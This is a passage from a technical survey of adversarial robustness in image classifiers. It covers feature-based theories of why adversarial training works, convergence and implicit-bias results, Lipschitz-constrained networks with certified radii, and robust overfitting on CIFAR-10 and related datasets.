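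The simulated attack uses a learning rate of 1,000 and $\varepsilon=1.2$. For a single neuron, it changes a non-robust patch by about $1{,}000B^3$. At $B=0.025$ the change is less than 0.02, but at $B=0.1$ it is 1, which erases the non-robust feature. The network can then no longer learn that feature from the perturbed examples, so $B$ stops growing.

The robust patch has strength 2, and the attack leaves it with a strength of at least 0.8. This lowers the growth rate of $A$ from $8A^2$ to no less than about $0.5A^2$, so $A$ keeps growing and eventually overtakes $B$. In the simulation, the change came after about 150 passes through the data. Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy but no robust accuracy, which began to rise only after the change.

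The simulation doesn't quite match the theorem, which requires $\alpha$ to be much larger than $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1.2$, an attacker could weaken the robust feature to 0.8 and add 1.2 units of the other class's robust feature to all sixteen patches, which would fool even a network that uses only robust features. Li and Li measured robust accuracy with PGD, so the increase is evidence of resistance to that attack only.

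### Robust and non-robust features in real images

Robust features aren't labeled in natural images, so Li and Li used trained networks to separate them from non-robust ones. For each image, they constructed another image with the same internal representation in a reference network. They treated the new images as containing the non-robust features if the reference network came from standard training, and the robust features if it came from adversarial training. They then measured the accuracy of standard and adversarially trained networks on both sets.

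| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on non-robust features | Accuracy on robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.6% | 0.04% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.7% | 0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN | Standard | 96.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
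| SVHN | Adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 77.0% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on non-robust features by 81 points and raised accuracy on robust features by only 7. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but most of the effect was the loss of non-robust features. The test is somewhat circular, because an adversarially trained network defines which features count as robust, and similar networks may do well on them for that reason alone.

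Li and Li also attacked CIFAR-10 networks by moving an image's representation towards that of an image from another class. When the attack used a standard network's representation, it changed the label to the target class in 54% to 80% of attempts against other standard networks, depending on the pair of classes. When it used an adversarially trained network's representation, it succeeded against standard networks in 1% to 11% of attempts. Both attacks usually failed against adversarially trained networks. For turning dogs into cats, the success rates were 15% with the standard network's representation and 26% with the adversarially trained network's.

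### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that standard training already learns most of each robust feature, along with a small, harmful part that adversarial training removes.

Their inputs have the form $x=\sum_j z_jM_j$ plus noise, where $M_1,\dots,M_d$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and only about $k$ of the $z_j$ are non-zero. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w_j^\star z_j$, for fixed numbers $w_j^\star$ of similar size. After standard training, many neurons have a weight vector close to

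$$w_j^\star M_j+\frac kd\sum_{l\ne j}w_l^\star M_l,$$

up to constants. The first term is the robust feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second a dense mixture, because it contains a little of every other feature.

A simplified network shows why the mixture is harmful. Let $d=10{,}000$ and $k=50$, let every $w_j^\star$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each non-zero $z_j$ have magnitude 0.14. The network has one neuron per feature and adds up the neurons' weighted sums, leaving out any smaller than 0.07. On an ordinary input, the mixture typically changes a neuron's weighted sum by only 0.005, and the network's output has magnitude about 1.25.

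Suppose an attacker moves the input by 0.05 along $\sum_jw_j^\star M_j$, in the direction that opposes the label. This changes the contribution of the pure features by only 0.025. But it also changes the mixture in each of the 50 active neurons by 0.025, or 1.25 in total, which is enough to flip the answer. Without the mixtures, the attacker would need a perturbation of about 0.14.

The mixtures build up because the label is the sign of $\sum_jw_j^\star z_j$, so every update, averaged over the examples, has a component along $\sum_jw_j^\star M_j$. Ordinary inputs contain so few features that the mixtures barely affect the loss, so training does little to remove them. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the network remains fragile even with unlimited data, a penalty on large weights and training time that grows faster than any polynomial in $d$.

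The attack direction is a label-weighted sum of features, much like the harmful direction for nearly orthogonal training points. In the earlier analysis of those points, training failed to produce large enough thresholds. Allen-Zhu and Li raise the thresholds by hand during training, and gradient descent still makes the network fragile, so suitable thresholds alone are not enough.

Adversarial training then starts from the standard network. It removes the mixtures by changing the weights only slightly relative to their size. The new network withstands every perturbation up to a certain length on almost all inputs, even though the attack used in training takes only one gradient step. However, the theorem guarantees only a narrow gap between the length at which the standard network fails, $k^{-(0.5+10c)}$, and the length that the new one withstands, $k^{-(0.5+c)}$, where $c$ is a small constant.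 If $c$ were 0.001 and $k$ were 1,000, the second length would be only 6% greater.

To test the idea on real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li compared neurons' weights after standard and adversarial training in two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10. For most neurons, the two sets of weights pointed in similar directions, and both differed greatly from the random starting weights. The standard ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained one had over 65% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy. If adversarial training started from the standard network, as in their theorem, we should expect some similarity, and it doesn't show that a network trained adversarially from random weights would end up close to the standard one.

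The two theories differ on whether adversarial training must learn new robust features. Li and Li give each class separate robust and fragile features, while Allen-Zhu and Li mix a fragile part into each robust feature. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table resemble purification more closely, because the standard network already had 61% accuracy on the robust features. On MNIST, the increase from 45% to 69% suggests that adversarial training also strengthened robust features.

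### Reaching a low robust training loss

Both theories assume a particular kind of data. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) considered more general data and studied when adversarial training reaches a low loss on the perturbed training examples, in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. They treat training as a repeated game. In each round, the attack perturbs the training examples, and gradient descent updates the weights using the network's loss on them.

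Their networks are wide enough for lazy training, which makes each round's loss nearly convex in the weights, so a standard result about such games applies. Suppose some weights $\theta^\star$ near the starting point have a low loss under every allowed perturbation. Whatever examples the attack chooses, $\theta^\star$ would have a low loss in every round. The result then gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_t)\ \le\ L_{\text{worst}}(\theta^\star)+\epsilon$$

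for enough steps $T$ and a wide enough network. Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss against the attack used in training, $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the loss at the worst allowed perturbations, and $\epsilon$ is a small error. At least one of the networks $\theta_t$ must therefore have a low loss against the attack.

The harder part is to prove that $\theta^\star$ exists. The argument of Gao and colleagues can require a width exponential in the input dimension. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced this to a polynomial for well-separated examples. They start from the function

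$$f^\star(x)=\sum_i y_i\,q(x_i^\top x),$$

where $q$ is a polynomial that is close to 1 when $x$ is near $x_i$ and close to 0 when $x$ is near any other training example. It is a smooth version of the network with one thresholded neuron per example. They then prove that a wide ReLU network can approximate $f^\star$ without moving far from its random starting weights.

For $n$ examples of length 1, the required width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\epsilon)^{1/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ can be as large as $\Delta(\Delta-2\rho)$. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between two training examples and $\rho$ is the perturbation size. For random inputs, $\Delta$ is about 1.22, so with $\rho=0.05$ the exponent $1/\gamma$ is about 0.7. If the closest pair were only 0.2 apart, the exponent would be 50 for the same $\rho$, and with 50,000 examples and $\epsilon=0.01$, $(n/\epsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ would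 be about $10^{335}$.

These results are compatible with Wang, Mianjy and colleagues' proof that lazy networks are fragile, because their theorem assumes that the random starting network has a sizeable output and gradient. Zhang and colleagues scale the initial weights so that both are close to zero in a wide network, which leaves little random behaviour for an attacker to exploit.

These convergence theorems guarantee a low loss only against the attack used in training. If that attack left every example unchanged, the guarantee would be the same as for standard training. A stronger attack gives a stronger guarantee, but it may still miss the worst perturbations. The theorems also guarantee a low loss only for some network reached during training, which may not be the final one.

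A low robust training loss also does not imply high robust accuracy on new inputs. The result of Zhang and colleagues applies even to labels chosen by coin flip, which no classifier can predict on new inputs.

### From training examples to new inputs

A small number of difficult examples can also reduce robustness on new inputs. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) study adversarial training in which a student network learns from a robust teacher network's output probabilities. In their model, some training images contain only one kind of feature, a robust one that the student cannot represent.

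If the teacher is confident about the difficult images, the loss keeps pushing the student to fit them. The student can fit them only by memorising their random noise, and its response to noise eventually outweighs the robust feature it has learned. Its robust accuracy then rises on the training set but falls on new inputs. If the teacher is uncertain about the difficult images, the loss doesn't keep pushing the student to fit them, and the student remains robust. The theorem needs only a few difficult images, between a constant number and a small multiple of $\log d$. Ordinary labels assign all the probability to one class, as a fully confident teacher would, so the same problem could arise in adversarial training without a teacher.

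Lee and Chung looked for such images by training 60 networks of each architecture, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds per method. With MobileNet-V2, a small network, all 60 got the same 8,979 training images wrong at the point in training when their robust accuracy peaked. With the much larger WRN-34-10, the number fell to 1,559. Most of the 8,979 images were therefore too difficult for the smaller network under these training methods, rather than mislabelled or impossible to classify robustly. Lack of capacity may thus contribute to poor robustness on new inputs even when a network can fit its training set.

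With a strong enough signal, a network can fit its training set and still be robust on new inputs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved this for a simplified vision transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight to give each patch of an image. One patch contains a signal vector of length $\|\mu\|$, which depends on the class, and the others contain only noise. The signals for the two classes are perpendicular. If $R$ is the ratio of signal to noise, training on $N$ examples gives three cases:

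- When the perturbation length $\tau$ is well below $\|\mu\|$ and $NR^2$ is at least of constant order, the network learns to attend to the signal, much as in standard training.
- When $\tau$ is a moderate share of $\|\mu\|$, the perturbations prevent attention from learning. The network weights all patches almost equally and behaves like a linear model, which needs more training steps and a larger $NR^2$.
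- When $\tau$ is at least $\|\mu\|$, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In both successful cases, the robust error on new inputs is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-C\,dR^2(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2\big)$$

for some constant $C$. Setting $\tau=0$ gives the bound on ordinary error. If that were one in 100 million, the bound for perturbations half as long as the signal would be one in 100.

An attacker can make the two classes identical once $\tau$ reaches about $0.71\|\mu\|$, as with Min and Vidal's perpendicular cluster centres. The theorem's upper limit on $\tau$ is an unspecified constant times $\|\mu\|$, so the constant must be below 0.71.

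In experiments on artificial data, Zhang, Ding and colleagues found high robust accuracy when $NR^2$ was large and low accuracy when it was small. They found the same pattern on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with added noise. But the basic attack used perturbations only 5% as long as the signal, and under small perturbations adversarial training behaves much like standard training. The data also contain no weak feature that standard training would prefer. The result therefore shows that a network can memorise the training set and still be robust, but it does not explain why adversarial training succeeds where standard training fails.

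### Learning rates and weight penalties

The whole course of adversarial training can be calculated for much simpler models. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies models whose output depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$. Each training step uses a new example from a mixture of two Gaussian classes. As the dimension grows, random variation between runs disappears, and a system of differential equations predicts the adversarial loss at every stage.

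Take least squares, where the model tries to match a number. If its error on an example is $r$, the worst Euclidean perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ increases the loss from $r^2$ to

$$(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|)^2.$$

In standard training without label noise, every error is zero at the best weights, so the updates stop there. With perturbations, the loss on individual examples stays positive unless $w=0$, and single-example updates generally keep changing the weights even at the optimum. A constant learning rate can guarantee steady progress towards the best weights in standard training on noiseless data, but Sabelli proved that none can in adversarial training on data from a single Gaussian class.

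In this simple case, training on the adversarial loss behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares on the same data with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty on $\|w\|^2$. If training converges, the final weights are exactly those of ordinary least squares with a suitable fixed penalty on $\|w\|^2$.

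## Margins, norms and Lipschitz constraints

A link like Sabelli's between adversarial training and a penalty on the weights holds for every linear classifier. It comes from a formula for the worst perturbation, which also lets a training method compute the input margin and maximise it directly. Deep networks have no such formula, so methods that aim for a large input margin restrict the network until a simple lower bound on the margin becomes useful.

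### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

For the classifier $\operatorname{sign}(w^\top x)$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by $y\,w^\top\delta$. The most an attacker can take away is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(-y\,w^\top\delta\big)=\varepsilon\|w\|_*,\qquad\text{where}\quad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1}w^\top u.$$

The quantity $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of $w$, and it depends on how the attacker measures size.

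| What the attacker must keep below $\varepsilon$ | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Move straight along or against $w$ | Euclidean length |
| Largest change to any coordinate | Change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ | Sum of absolute values |
| Sum of absolute changes | Change only the coordinate with the largest weight | Largest absolute value |

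The robust radius at an example is $y\,w^\top x/\|w\|_*$, and the exponential loss at the worst perturbation is $\exp(-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)$. This loss is convex in $w$, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### The same limit, reached sooner

Against Euclidean perturbations, adversarial training leads to the same linear classifier as standard training. The attack reduces every example's distance to the boundary by the same $\varepsilon$, so the classifier with the largest margin is still the best. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that the two methods converge to this classifier at different speeds.

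Their example has one training point, $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, so the largest possible robust radius is 1. Suppose the weights start at $(0,10)$. Standard gradient descent never changes the second weight, so the first has to reach about 20.6 before the radius is 0.9. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1, this takes about 900 million steps. Adversarial training with perturbations of length 0.9 reaches that radius in 13 steps. Each of its updates also subtracts a multiple of the weight vector $w$, which shrinks the useless second weight.

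When the second weight starts at $c$, standard training needs a number of steps exponential in $c$ to reach radius $\alpha$. Charles and colleagues state a lower bound of $e^{c/(1-\alpha)}$ steps, which is too high. For $c=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the bound is more than seven steps, but gradient descent needs only two. The exponent is closer to $c\alpha/\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$. With adversarial training, the number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of examples and in $1/(\gamma-\alpha)$, where $\gamma$ is the largest possible radius.

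This speed depends on gradient descent as well as on the adversarial examples. Charles and colleagues also considered a learner that, after each round of attacks, may return any linear classifier that fits all the original and adversarial examples so far. An adversarial example for one classifier moves the input against that classifier's weights, which barely affects a classifier with nearly perpendicular weights. High-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so this learner can return fragile classifiers for exponentially many rounds. Gradient descent avoids this because each update makes a small correction to the current weights.

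### Matching the optimiser to the attack

When the attacker can change every coordinate a little, the choice of optimiser affects the final classifier as well as the speed of training. Steepest descent methods fix a norm and, among all steps of a given size in that norm, take the one that lowers the loss fastest. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. The sum of absolute values gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the largest absolute value gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

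*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* combines this family with the dual-norm formula. For linear classifiers on separable data, standard training with coordinate descent tends to the classifier most robust to attacks that limit the change to each coordinate. Sign descent tends to the one most robust to attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes. Neither method needs adversarial examples or a value for $\varepsilon$, which adversarial training requires in advance.

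Suppose the input $x=(1,\,0.3,\dots,0.3)$ has 101 coordinates and label $+1$, and $-x$ has label $-1$. Starting from zero, gradient descent returns weights proportional to $x$. The resulting classifier has a robust radius of 3.2 in Euclidean distance, but changing every coordinate by 0.32 is enough to reach the boundary. Coordinate descent uses only the first coordinate, which reduces the Euclidean radius to 1 but means an attacker has to change that coordinate by 1, rather than 0.32, to reach the boundary.

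Adversarial training can correct gradient descent here, but only if the attack is strong enough. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied adversarial training with steepest descent in the limit of small steps. They proved that, among the classifiers that are correct on the training set under every allowed perturbation, it finds the one whose weights are smallest in the optimiser's norm. In the example, gradient descent then gives each coordinate a weight proportional to $\max(x_j-\varepsilon,0)$. Training with $\varepsilon=0.2$ raises the radius only from 0.32 to 0.35. Training with $\varepsilon=0.3$ gives the 100 weak coordinates zero weight and raises the radius to 1. Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that all these steepest-descent optimisers find the same classifier at the largest $\varepsilon$ that any linear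 classifier can withstand.

### Sparse and dense data

The optimiser's norm also affects how well robustness carries over from the training examples to new inputs. Let $w^\star$ be the weights of the true rule, and suppose the attacker can change each of $d$ coordinates by $\varepsilon$. The attack adds a term to the error bound. This term is proportional to $\varepsilon\|w^\star\|_1$ for coordinate descent, where $\|w^\star\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and to $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|w^\star\|_2$ for gradient descent. If 4 of 512 weights equal 1 and the rest are zero, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ is 4 for coordinate descent and about 45 for gradient descent, while if all 512 weights equal 1, it is 512 for both.

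Tsilivis and colleagues derived four cases from the full bounds, depending on whether the rule and the inputs are each sparse (few non-zero entries) or dense (many).

| True rule | Inputs | Better bound without an attack | Better bound under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | Similar | Coordinate descent |
| Sparse | Dense | Coordinate descent | Coordinate descent |
| Dense | Sparse | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
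| Dense | Dense | Similar | Similar |

These are upper bounds on the error, so they can't show which method actually does better. In simulations with a dense rule and dense inputs, the two methods did about equally well in standard training, as predicted. But in adversarial training with few examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent, which the bounds had not predicted. With a sparse rule and dense inputs, coordinate descent did better in standard training, and better by a wider margin in adversarial training.

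In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) avoided loose bounds by calculating the exact error for Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the dimension and the number of examples grow together. They found that penalising the dual norm of the perturbation can improve both robustness and accuracy. When data is scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the perturbations grow.

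Changing the architecture can change the effective norm even if the optimiser stays the same. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is a difference of two squares, $w_j=a_j^2-b_j^2$. The smallest value of $a_j^2+b_j^2$ that produces $w_j$ is $|w_j|$, so a preference for small parameters becomes a preference for a small sum of absolute weights. The network represents the same functions as an ordinary linear model. The theorem guarantees only a KKT point, but in the simulations gradient descent on this network had much the same advantage as coordinate descent. *Bridging the Gap* describes a similar effect for two-layer linear convolutional networks. Gradient descent makes them as robust as possible to perturbations whose strength is limited at every spatial frequency, though attackers don't usually limit perturbations this way.

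### What carries over to deep networks

Linear theory is a poor guide to choosing an optimiser for a deep network. Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using adversarial training in which the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set. On test images, sign descent's robust accuracy was 4.11 points higher, averaged over three runs, although in linear models sign descent suits a different kind of attacker. With convolutional networks the order reversed, and the gap was larger for smaller training sets and stronger attacks. The optimiser therefore affects robustness on new images, but nobody can yet predict which one will do better.

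The optimiser's norm is hard to relate to the attacker's because the first measures weights and the second measures changes to inputs. The dual norm connects them in a linear classifier, where each weight multiplies one input coordinate, but there is no such simple connection in a network with several layers.

In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) extended the margin theorem for homogeneous networks to steepest descent in any norm, again in the limit of small steps. The theorem concerns the parameter margin measured in the optimiser's norm, not the input margin. In their experiments with artificial data, larger margins didn't explain which networks did better on new inputs. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent as soon as the network fitted the data helped only slightly, whereas using coordinate descent from the start helped much more.

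Results on explicit penalties don't carry over directly to neural networks either. For linear classifiers, an extremely small penalty on the dual norm is enough to find the most robust solution. But in *Bridging the Gap*, reducing the penalty in TRADES on CIFAR-10 made robustness worse.

### Certifying a prediction

A training method that directly maximised a deep network's input margin would need the distance from each example to the decision boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that, for ReLU networks, even checking whether that distance exceeds a given value is NP-complete. A known Lipschitz constant gives an easily computed lower bound on this distance.

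Let the network give each class $i$ a score $F_i(x)$, and suppose the whole vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz, so that moving the input by a distance $s$ moves the scores by at most $s$. The gap between two scores can be written as

$$F_i(x)-F_j(x)=(e_i-e_j)^\top F(x),$$

where $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The vector $e_i-e_j$ has length $\sqrt2$, so the gap changes by at most $\sqrt2\,s$. If the highest score leads every other by more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, no perturbation of length up to $\varepsilon$ can change the answer. One evaluation of the network is enough to establish this.

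A large gap is weak evidence of robustness without the Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a much smaller gap, but its prediction was guaranteed to stay the same within a radius of 0.24.

The constraint doesn't rule out robust classifiers. If two classes are at least $2r$ apart, half the difference between an input's distances to them is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input. Its sign gives the prediction of the nearest-class classifier that Yang and colleagues used, and it certifies a radius of at least $r$ at every input in either class. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz networks with skip connections and ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function, though the required network may be large.

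### Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, this constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU has constant 1.

In an ordinary trained network, the product is usually far too large to be useful. Thirty layers with constant 2 give a bound of about a billion. The true constant may be much smaller, because one layer can shrink the directions that another stretches. Orthogonal matrices avoid most of this slack, since they preserve the length of every vector. There are three main ways to keep the weight matrices orthogonal or close to it:

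- **A penalty** on the difference between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix pulls each weight matrix $W$ towards orthogonality. It leaves some error, so it doesn't strictly guarantee a constant of 1.
- **A formula** can compute the weights from unrestricted parameters. For any square matrix $\theta$, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ is orthogonal, so ordinary gradient descent can train $\theta$. The cost is that training must evaluate the formula at every step.
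- **A modified optimiser** can start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each step, so that the weights never leave the set of orthogonal matrices.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used small rotations to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They approximated each rotation with a few matrix multiplications and corrected the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, which take a lot of computation to constrain, with one-pixel shifts of some channels. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances exactly.

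Attention layers, the core of transformers, are not Lipschitz. Their weights depend on products of the input with itself, so the output can change arbitrarily fast as the input grows. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Losses that reward a margin

A network that divides all its scores by 1,000 is still 1-Lipschitz and gives the same answers, but its certificates are 1,000 times smaller. The loss therefore has to reward large gaps. A simple choice is

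$$\max\{0,\ \sqrt2\,\varepsilon-M(x,y)\},$$

where $M(x,y)$ is the lead of the correct class over its closest competitor. The loss is zero once the network certifies the example at radius $\varepsilon$. Another method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct score before computing the usual loss, so the network has to win by more than that amount. GloRo, a third method, adds an "abstain" class whose score is $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ above the runner-up's. The network then loses to "abstain" whenever it can't certify its answer.

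A 1-Lipschitz network can't keep lowering such a loss by scaling up its weights, as an ordinary homogeneous network can. If two examples with different labels are a distance $D$ apart, their leads can't add up to more than $\sqrt2\,D$. Once the sum reaches this limit, the network can increase one lead only by reducing the other.

How the loss divides the network's limited capacity among examples therefore matters. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduces a loss that puts less emphasis on examples whose margins are already comfortable, which leaves more capacity for the others. Prach and Lampert cite a large comparison in which architectures with very different memory and computing needs reached similar robust accuracy.

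### Certified accuracy and its cost

The table shows results that Hu and colleagues report. BRONet is the network from the 2025 paper on logit annealing, and the Cayley network dates from 2021. The radii are Euclidean distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | Dataset | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | CIFAR-10 | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
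| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-100 | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| LipNeXt | Tiny-ImageNet | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

Li and Li's standard network had 95.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best constrained network in the table trained without generated images is about 11 points lower, and the best trained with them is 3 points lower. The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the radius used in training. On ImageNet, a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy when trained for a radius of 0.14, and 41.0% and 22.4% when trained for a radius of 1. An earlier, much smaller network had only 14.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

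Some of LipNeXt's advantage comes from its size. Its best CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters, against 68 million for BRONet. A version with 64 million parameters, trained without generated images, was close to BRONet in certified accuracy at radius 0.14 and about 3 points ahead at 0.42. Larger networks needed more data to become more robust at the larger radii. Without generated images, enlarging this version to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, a further increase in size helped at every radius.

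On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% without using generated images. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion that earlier robust ImageNet networks were too small, although clean accuracy also rose by 11 percentage points.

These radii are small compared with the attacks in most work on adversarial training. An attacker who changes each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates by the usual 0.031 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, which is 12 times the radius of 0.14. A certified accuracy of 81.7% at 0.14 therefore doesn't mean that the network is more robust than one with 50% accuracy under the usual attack. But certified accuracy is only a lower bound, because the scores may change more slowly than the constraint allows, which would make the true distance to the boundary larger than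 the certified one.

Randomized smoothing gets a Lipschitz bound without constraining the weights. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the top two classes win with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the certified radius is

$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

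where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $\sigma=0.25$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.32. But the method usually needs thousands of evaluations per input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability because it has to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from samples.

The guarantee of a Lipschitz network is proved for exact arithmetic, and software can break it. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the original GloRo code in which a model appeared to be certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though the auditors found adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, the certified radius is too large. LipNeXt doesn't rely on that estimate, but it trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its certificates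 depend on how close the stored matrices stay to orthogonal.

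## What image classifiers show about the competing explanations

A certificate shows how robust a network is on an image, but not why the network fails on others. In the theorems, researchers can isolate one cause of fragility because they design the data. For photographs, nobody knows how large a robust network must be or how many examples it takes to find one, so researchers have to judge the explanations by what they predict about trained networks.

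| Main obstacle | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Network size | Robust error stays high even on the training images |
| Amount of data | Robust accuracy is high on training images and low on test images |
| The optimiser's choice of network | The same architecture becomes robust under a different training objective |
| Computation | No efficient method succeeds, even with ample data |

More than one prediction can hold, because different obstacles may be responsible for errors on different images.

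Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, with an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Researchers usually test networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their lowest known accuracy under attack. For a given network, this is lower than its accuracy under AutoAttack if another attack has fooled it more often.

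### One architecture, two objectives

WideResNet-28-10 is a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. After standard training, its accuracy on RobustBench is 94.8% on clean images and 0% under attack. After a form of adversarial training on the same 50,000 images, its accuracy is 90.0% on clean images and 36.6% under attack. The prediction about the optimiser therefore holds. The prediction about network size fails, because Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack.

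This is weaker evidence against gradient descent than it may seem, because adversarial training would improve robustness under either of two explanations. Among the networks that fit the training images, gradient descent may tend to find the fragile ones, as it provably does on clustered data. Or nearly all networks that fit the images may be fragile, in which case almost any method using the standard loss would return a fragile one.

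### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it continues too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

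| Dataset | Largest change per coordinate | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

These errors are for a PGD attack, and the final figures are averages over the last five passes. The ImageNet error varied widely between those passes.

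A shortage of data would make the gap widen in this way. But the final network is also less robust than the data allow. Gradient descent reached a more robust network partway through training, then moved to one with a lower training loss. Stopping at the right moment raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 percentage points with the same images, architecture and objective. (Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose that moment, so the gain would be slightly smaller in practice.) Too little data and a poor choice of network therefore overlap as explanations here. Gradient descent minimizes the training loss, which is a poor guide to robustness on new images when there are few examples.

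Changing the size of the network did not remove robust overfitting. Weight penalties and data augmentation reduced it to varying degrees, but none did better than early stopping. When unlabelled images were added, robustness fluctuated a lot during training, but at some points it was better than early stopping alone could achieve.

Early stopping also accounts for most of the apparent benefit of TRADES, a new training objective. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which looked like a large improvement over ordinary adversarial training. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training reached 43.2% against the same kind of attack.

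*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting is much milder with perturbations of size 2/255 than with 8/255. This fits the data explanation, because in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square of the perturbation size, so perturbations four times as large require 16 times as many examples.

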